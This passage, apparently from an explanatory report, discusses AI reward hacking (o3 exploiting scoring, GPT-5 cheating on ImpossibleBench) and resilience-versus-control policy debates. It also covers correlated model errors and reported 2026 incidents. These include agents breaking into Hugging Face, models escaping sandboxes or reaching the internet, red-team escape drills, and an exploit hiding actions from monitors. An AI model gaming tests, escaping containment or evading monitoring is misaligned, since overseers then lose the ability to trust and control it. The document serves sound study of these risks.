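Evaluators have found a related problem in frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time. METR, which tests such models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of runs on a broader set of software tasks. The model could see how the scoring worked in the research tasks, which probably explains much of the difference. o3 probably did not misunderstand what users wanted, because when METR described this behaviour to it and asked whether it matched the user's intentions, it said no all ten times.

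In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification. A model could pass only by violating the specification, so every pass counted as cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one version, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

Passing a fixed set of tests is a bounded goal, since a model gains nothing more once it has passed them all. Bounding a goal does not stop a system from pursuing the wrong one, but it can reduce the damage by removing the incentive to continue.

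Repeated failure seems to make cheating more likely. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, 2026) found that a pattern of internal activity associated with desperation helped cause a model to cheat after it repeatedly failed software tests. Pihlakas and colleagues cite this finding alongside their suggestion that long, repetitive tasks push a model's internal state towards erratic behaviour. They did not measure internal states in BioBlue, so the connection is speculative.

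### Optimisation, imitation or loss of context

The training experiments show optimisation in the ordinary sense, because the training method raises the proxy and the harm follows. Imitation fits the flips in the published *BioBlue* runs better than optimisation does. A language model predicts how a text continues, and in these tasks the text is mostly its own earlier replies. Additions that rise by exactly five, or a split that shifts by one unit per step until it reaches the limit, look like number patterns the model is continuing. A later abstract of *BioBlue* also favours this explanation.

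Imitation would also explain how a model that has been acting correctly flips into runaway behaviour. Just before GPT-4o mini's first runaway, random fluctuations had lowered the second variable several times in a row, and the model had correctly added two or three units at each step. It then kept adding units when they were no longer needed, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku kept correcting after the totals were equal.

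Other experiments have found similar behaviour. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied and colleagues report that language models tend to choose the action that appears most often in their history, even when it yields little reward. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) reports that a model succeeded less often when it repeated sequences of actions more (a correlation of −0.69). Moderate random errors in the model's observations reduced this repetition, which may be why they also improved its success. Neither these results nor the later abstract explains why the BioBlue models managed one variable well but failed with two.

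Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that training may have taught the models to act as if more is better. For example, developers who add up a model's scores on different goals don't reward it for balancing them. This could explain the lopsided harvests, but not the steady rise in increments of five.

Simple loss of context is a less likely explanation, because the conversation was far from its maximum length and GPT-4o mini kept the first variable near its target while the second ran away. The model may still have given too little weight to the instruction that excess counts as failure.

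Pihlakas has proposed tests that could distinguish between these explanations, such as hiding the history, repeating the instructions and inserting a flip into the record of a sound run. Hiding the history is a fair test because the latest state contains everything the model needs to choose the best action. The table shows what each explanation predicts for two of these tests and for a third, in which researchers invent a history of ever smaller additions to a variable that is already too low.

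| Change to the task | Model copies its past actions | Model tends to maximise | Model loses track of instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the instructions and latest state only | Flips mostly stop | Flips continue | Flips mostly stop |
| Keep the history, repeat the instructions at every step | Flips continue | Flips continue | Flips mostly stop |
| Invent a history of shrinking additions | Additions keep shrinking | Additions rise and overshoot the target | No consistent direction |

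The test with an invented history is the most informative, because copying and maximising would push the variable in opposite directions. Researchers would need to run all three tests on current models enough times to estimate how often each fails. If copying is the cause, developers could easily prevent many flips by removing old actions from the model's input. If the cause is a learned tendency to maximise, they would have to change the training, for example by using rewards with diminishing returns.

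## Resilience and control in societies with advanced AI

Whatever goals developers give their AI systems, some systems will fail and some people will misuse them. A government can restrict who may build or use the most capable systems, an approach its advocates call control or nonproliferation. It can also let the systems spread and make the rest of society better at absorbing the harm. Foresters face a similar choice between putting out every fire and keeping a forest that can survive fires, but they can study tree rings that record centuries of past fires. The evidence on AI is mostly arguments, comparisons with older technologies and a few months of events in 2026.

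### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience, which they define much as the ecologists do. They expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations have to redesign their work before they gain much from a new tool. Electricity noticeably raised productivity only after nearly 40 years, once factory owners had rearranged their buildings around production lines. Slow change would give people time to notice harm and respond.

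Narayanan and Kapoor object to control mainly because it relies on a single barrier. If only three companies may hold a dangerous model, one theft or cheaper training method would remove the protection, and nobody outside those companies would be prepared. Many products would also run on the same few models, so an attacker could exploit the same flaw in all of them, as computer worms in the 2000s exploited flaws shared by computers running Microsoft Windows.

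Falling costs weaken the barrier further. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) report in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. At that rate, a system that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years and $100,000 in six. A regulator who policed a fixed level of capability would oversee a handful of companies at first, but eventually thousands of small firms and hobbyists.

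Bernardi and colleagues therefore want societies to adapt as well, by reducing the harm from capabilities that have already spread. They distinguish three kinds of measure, which act at different stages. For example, if criminals use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords, the company can make staff addresses harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise the emails (defence) and plant false documents on its servers so that stolen files are worth less (remedy). If 1,000 attempts a year succeed 10% of the time and each success costs $1 million, the company loses $100 million a year. Halving the number of attempts, the success rate and the cost of each success reduces the yearly loss to $12.5 million.

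To choose such measures, a society has to repeatedly assess the risks, pick responses, carry them out and measure the results. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" for the capacity to keep this cycle going, a concept closely related to adaptive management. They concede that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some harm may become permanent if a response comes even slightly late. Even after the dangers of smoking were widely understood, governments took decades to act against it.

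Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My techno-optimism* (2023) for speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software. He also prefers technologies that need no central authority. An air filter protects people in a building from both natural and engineered viruses, without anyone having to identify the attacker. The preference for defence is harder to apply to a program that finds flaws in software, because the program helps whoever runs it first, whether attacker or defender.

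The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts at resilience as "uneven and largely untested". People also disagree about what they want to preserve. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) points out that coping with a shock can mean keeping an existing system intact, while adapting to it can mean replacing that system. For example, one school might buy software to detect AI-written essays so that it can keep its old way of teaching, while another changes its teaching by switching to oral exams, and both could call their policy resilient.

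### Evidence from computer security

Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they point out that automated tools anyone could download have for years found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained more than attackers, partly because they had fuller access to their own systems, and governments never had to restrict the tools. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, that 15-year-olds could for a time bring down major shopping sites, and that many hospitals, schools and power grids are still poorly defended.

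A flaw that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 supports their argument, but it also shows that even when AI finds flaws quickly, people still have to release and install the repairs. The company's AI agents had found the flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data, and attackers could have used it to run their own code on other people's machines. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), programmers had already fixed the error in February, before anyone knew that it was a security risk, but had not released a new version. Users therefore remained exposed for months.

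How much it helps to restrict access to a new AI model depends on how quickly defenders repair their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so keeping a new model private gives defenders about that much time to prepare. That is enough for a hospital that installs repairs within two months, but not for one that takes two years. They conclude that governments should focus mostly on repairs, although they accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

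They also explain that governments neglect resilience because it requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, hospitals and utilities, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order. This counts against their own proposal, because a defence that needs so many bodies to act in time may fail if the government cannot organise them.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* challenges the premise of slow change. It accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Kapoor and Narayanan do not apply their own argument about slow adoption to misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without the reorganisation a factory needs to adopt a new technology.

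### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. No government could have kept the method secret for long or removed the materials from every home. Bostrom considers it luck that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

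Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

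History cannot settle the question, because even if each of 100 major inventions had carried a 3% chance of being a black ball (a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it), there would still have been about a 5% chance of drawing none. The record is also biased, since a civilisation destroyed this way would leave no one to record it.

Individuals can pose a danger even if very few of them want to do harm. If one person in a million were willing and able to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight. Bostrom adds that halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, and the number needed to cause devastation is between 1 and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Cutting their number to 5,000 prevents devastation only if the number needed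 is between 5,000 and 10,000, which has a probability of log₁₀ 2 divided by 4, or about 7.5%.

Bostrom concludes that a general defence would require strong global governance and policing that could intercept almost any plot. As an illustration, he describes a world where everyone wears cameras and microphones that AI systems monitor. He calculates that this would cost $140 a person each year, less than 1% of world output.

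Errors and abuse could do harm that far outweighs the expense of the equipment. If the system recognised 99% of the 8,000 plotters and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, it would flag about 8 million innocent people, roughly a thousand for every plotter. Its operators would also hold enormous power over everyone, so danger from rulers might replace the danger from individuals. Bostrom leaves these drawbacks for a fuller assessment, while *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* rejects worldwide surveillance as unhelpful even if the hypothesis is true. The eradication of smallpox shows that a worldwide campaign of control can work, but plotters, unlike a virus, can deliberately hide from inspectors.

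### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on rival states, instead of a world authority, to stop one another from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues expect any state that comes close to alarm the others, because it might lose control of the system or use it to dominate them. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and hidden tampering, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, fire missiles at data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. It also proposes tracking advanced chips and guarding models against theft, to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists.

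Hendrycks and colleagues distrust trial and error because AI systems may soon do AI research without human help. A developer could run 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. Nobody could safely rehearse the later stages at full scale, and people who lost control could not return to an earlier, safer arrangement. Adaptive management has the same problem when the only way to find a threshold is to cross it. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless reject a single, fixed solution. They think people would have to keep adjusting safeguards throughout, because nobody can foresee every way the process might fail.

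According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), deterrence risks military escalation and would probably slow AI progress without stopping it for good. If developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone and would be dangerously unstable. Each government would also have to judge how close its rivals were to superintelligence, and a false alarm could start a war.

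Both deterrence and chip controls depend on a physical bottleneck. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI has no such bottleneck, because the main techniques are well known and rivals can match the best models within months. The uranium comparison fits the newest models, which need huge numbers of chips, better than it fits models with abilities that were new two years ago.

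### Local and global harm

Advocates of resilience expect people to learn from the shocks they survive, while advocates of control want to prevent shocks that nobody would survive. The two sides can reason equally well and still disagree. Suppose, for example, that ten countries each write their own rules for a dangerous technology, and each has an independent 20% chance of making a serious mistake. A single world authority would have the same 20% chance.

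| | Ten separate authorities | One world authority |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of countries under mistaken rules | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of a mistake in at least one country | 89% | 20% |
| Chance of a mistake in every country | 1 in 10 million | 20% |

If a mistake harms only the country that makes it, ten national authorities are better than one, because on average eight countries get the rules right and the other two can copy them. If one mistake anywhere harms everyone, a single authority is much safer. But when that authority makes a mistake, no country has better rules to compare with, so the mistake may last.

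Much of the dispute therefore concerns facts about each danger, such as how far the harm spreads and whether anyone can undo it. AI-written scams happen often and do limited damage, so companies can learn from them. An engineered virus could spread from one laboratory to every country. Here the two sides already recommend similar measures. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored providers make all synthetic DNA, and Kapoor and Narayanan want suppliers to screen orders for it. They call screening resilience because it leaves AI companies alone, but it still restricts who can obtain a dangerous material.

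They disagree more sharply about open models. Narayanan and Kapoor sort policies for resilience into four groups. They expect three of the groups, which contain measures such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, to help however AI develops. The fourth includes releasing models openly and encouraging competition. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. But a government cannot recall an open model once people have copied it, so releasing models openly is harder to reverse than most policies.

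### When AI models make the same mistakes

Several defences provide little extra protection if they all fail together. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four possible answers, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer made especially similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models also made similar errors even when they came from different developers.

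Goel and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Models' mistakes grew more similar as the models became more capable, and models acting as judges favoured answers from models like themselves. Faulty tests may explain part of the similarity in mistakes, because if the official answer to a question is wrong, every good model will make the same "mistake". But they cannot explain why judges favour similar models.

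Suppose a bank uses one model to make decisions and a second to check them. Each case has four possible answers, and each model is wrong on 10% of cases. The bank misses an error when both models give the same wrong answer. If their errors are independent and spread evenly across the wrong answers, both are wrong on 1% of cases, and the bank misses errors in about 0.3%. Now suppose instead that the checker is wrong on half the cases the first model gets wrong, and that the two give the same wrong answer in 60% of those shared errors. The bank then misses errors in 3% of cases, about nine times as many.

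Copies of one model can act even more alike. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part in breaking into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the month before. The agents had also been exchanging messages, so similarity was not the only reason they acted together.

These results weaken the argument that more competition among AI developers makes society resilient. Hospitals that buy from different AI companies may still fail together, like banks that diversify in the same way. Restricting AI to fewer developers would not solve the problem, since it would leave fewer kinds of model. A human reviewer or a physical lock may add more protection than another model would, because it fails for different reasons than models do. A regulator could measure how often two systems fail on the same cases before approving one as a check on the other.

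### Economies and states that stop needing people

A society might lose control of its future without any sudden shock. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to keep running. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and workers receive about 60% of national income. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems took over most of this work, people could still vote and shop, but institutions would have less reason to respond to them.

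This outcome could arise without anyone planning it. Companies would replace staff with AI and states would automate their armies, both to keep up with rivals. The result would resemble runaway optimisation by a whole society, with profit or national power as the proxy objective. Giving each AI system a bounded goal might not prevent this, because it could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

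People might not object in time, because their incomes could keep rising. Suppose household spending makes up 70% of an economy and grows by 2% a year, while the rest, driven by AI, grows by 10%. After 30 years, households spend 81% more, but their share of the economy has fallen to about 20%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They also fear an absolute form, in which AI companies outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

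One remedy would be for the state to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would make people depend on a government that no longer depended on them. They compare such a government to those of rentier states, which live on oil revenue instead of taxes and often listen less to their citizens. Norway, however, was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to strengthen dictatorship, though other political scientists disagree. Oil states also still need human soldiers and police, so they are only a partial test of the argument.

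In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. Job losses could also provoke strikes, new political parties and bans. People might even act before the losses arrive, because they expect them. Such reactions would make a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely. But strikes and protests work best while employers and governments need people's cooperation, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to decline. Resistance would therefore be most effective early on, when the harm was still hard to see.

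National statistics show little sign of the process so far. Kapoor and Narayanan cite average economic growth and unemployment below 5% in the United States. These figures support their view that AI spreads slowly, but they cannot rule out the process, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to happen gradually as AI systems improve.

### How much one generation should steer

If people keep control of the future, they still have to decide how much of it to settle in advance. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this in the essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024). He takes seriously the fear that AI systems with alien values could take over, but he worries that the argument for preventing this could also justify seizing power from other people. If a small difference in values leads to disaster once someone optimises strongly enough, then other people's values are dangerous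 too.

Carlsmith also considers C. S. Lewis's fear, in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), that one generation would learn to shape the values of all later ones and so rule over them. He shares the concern about tyranny but does not think all influence over future values is tyrannical. Parents and teachers cannot avoid such influence. Carlsmith looks to liberal norms such as tolerance and respect for other people's boundaries, and thinks people may owe some of the same consideration to AI systems.

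These norms give a reason to prefer controls that later generations can remove. Those generations can choose whether to renew a ban that expires after five years, but they might be unable to remove a surveillance system strong enough to crush all opposition. Refusing to steer is not neutral, because competition between companies and states would then decide much of the outcome. The norms are harder to apply to a danger that only permanent control could prevent. Bostrom's hypothesis allows for such dangers, and liberal norms alone do not determine how much freedom people should give up to avoid them.

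### The pauses and pacing proposals of 2026

In 2026 some AI developers began to slow themselves down. In July, more than a thousand of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate pause. They argued that society might need more time, but that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

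OpenAI paused some of its training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September.

Later that month, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments, much as Netflix deliberately switches off its own servers. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and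 resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

Earlier in the year, two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told them that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs.

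OpenAI used a temporary restriction to learn from a survivable accident, which is what advocates of resilience hope for. But the tests also found escape routes that the company had not known about, so surviving this escape is weak evidence that it would survive one by a more capable system. The pauses are only slight evidence against the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that mutual restraint between major powers is implausible, because no government gave up a military capability.

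UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, postponed the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if security had not improved enough. Smaller research projects continued.

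Amodei also called for federal law, because voluntary measures would not bind every company. His proposals include risk assessments before each new round of training, independent experts working inside companies, and a regulator that could block dangerous releases. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence.

A limit needs a measurement that companies cannot easily get around. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports that, under his plan, developers would agree not to go below a set score until they could monitor their models well enough. The reported scores are about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the latest models. Perplexity as usually defined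 cannot fall below 1, so these figures are probably its logarithm or something similar. Pachocki concedes that better reasoning methods can make a model more capable without changing its score. Perplexity is therefore also a proxy, and a company could respect the limit while its systems became more dangerous.

Although Buterin prefers decentralisation, in *d/acc: one year later* (2025) he suggests building controls into industrial AI chips so that governments could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. This would be harder to evade than a limit on test scores, but the controls would have to be installed before the emergency, and whoever operated them would have great power.

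Opponents of a slowdown in the United States often argue that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, an 11-day pause across the whole American industry would shrink its lead by about 6%, and a six-week pause by about 21%. The lead might shrink less than this, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from.

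Limits on computing power might also set AI developers back less than expected, since each further step in capability requires several times more computing power. If a developer normally doubles its computing power every six months, giving up a quarter of it would put the developer about two and a half months behind schedule. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate its developers without an agreement with China and still keep its lead.
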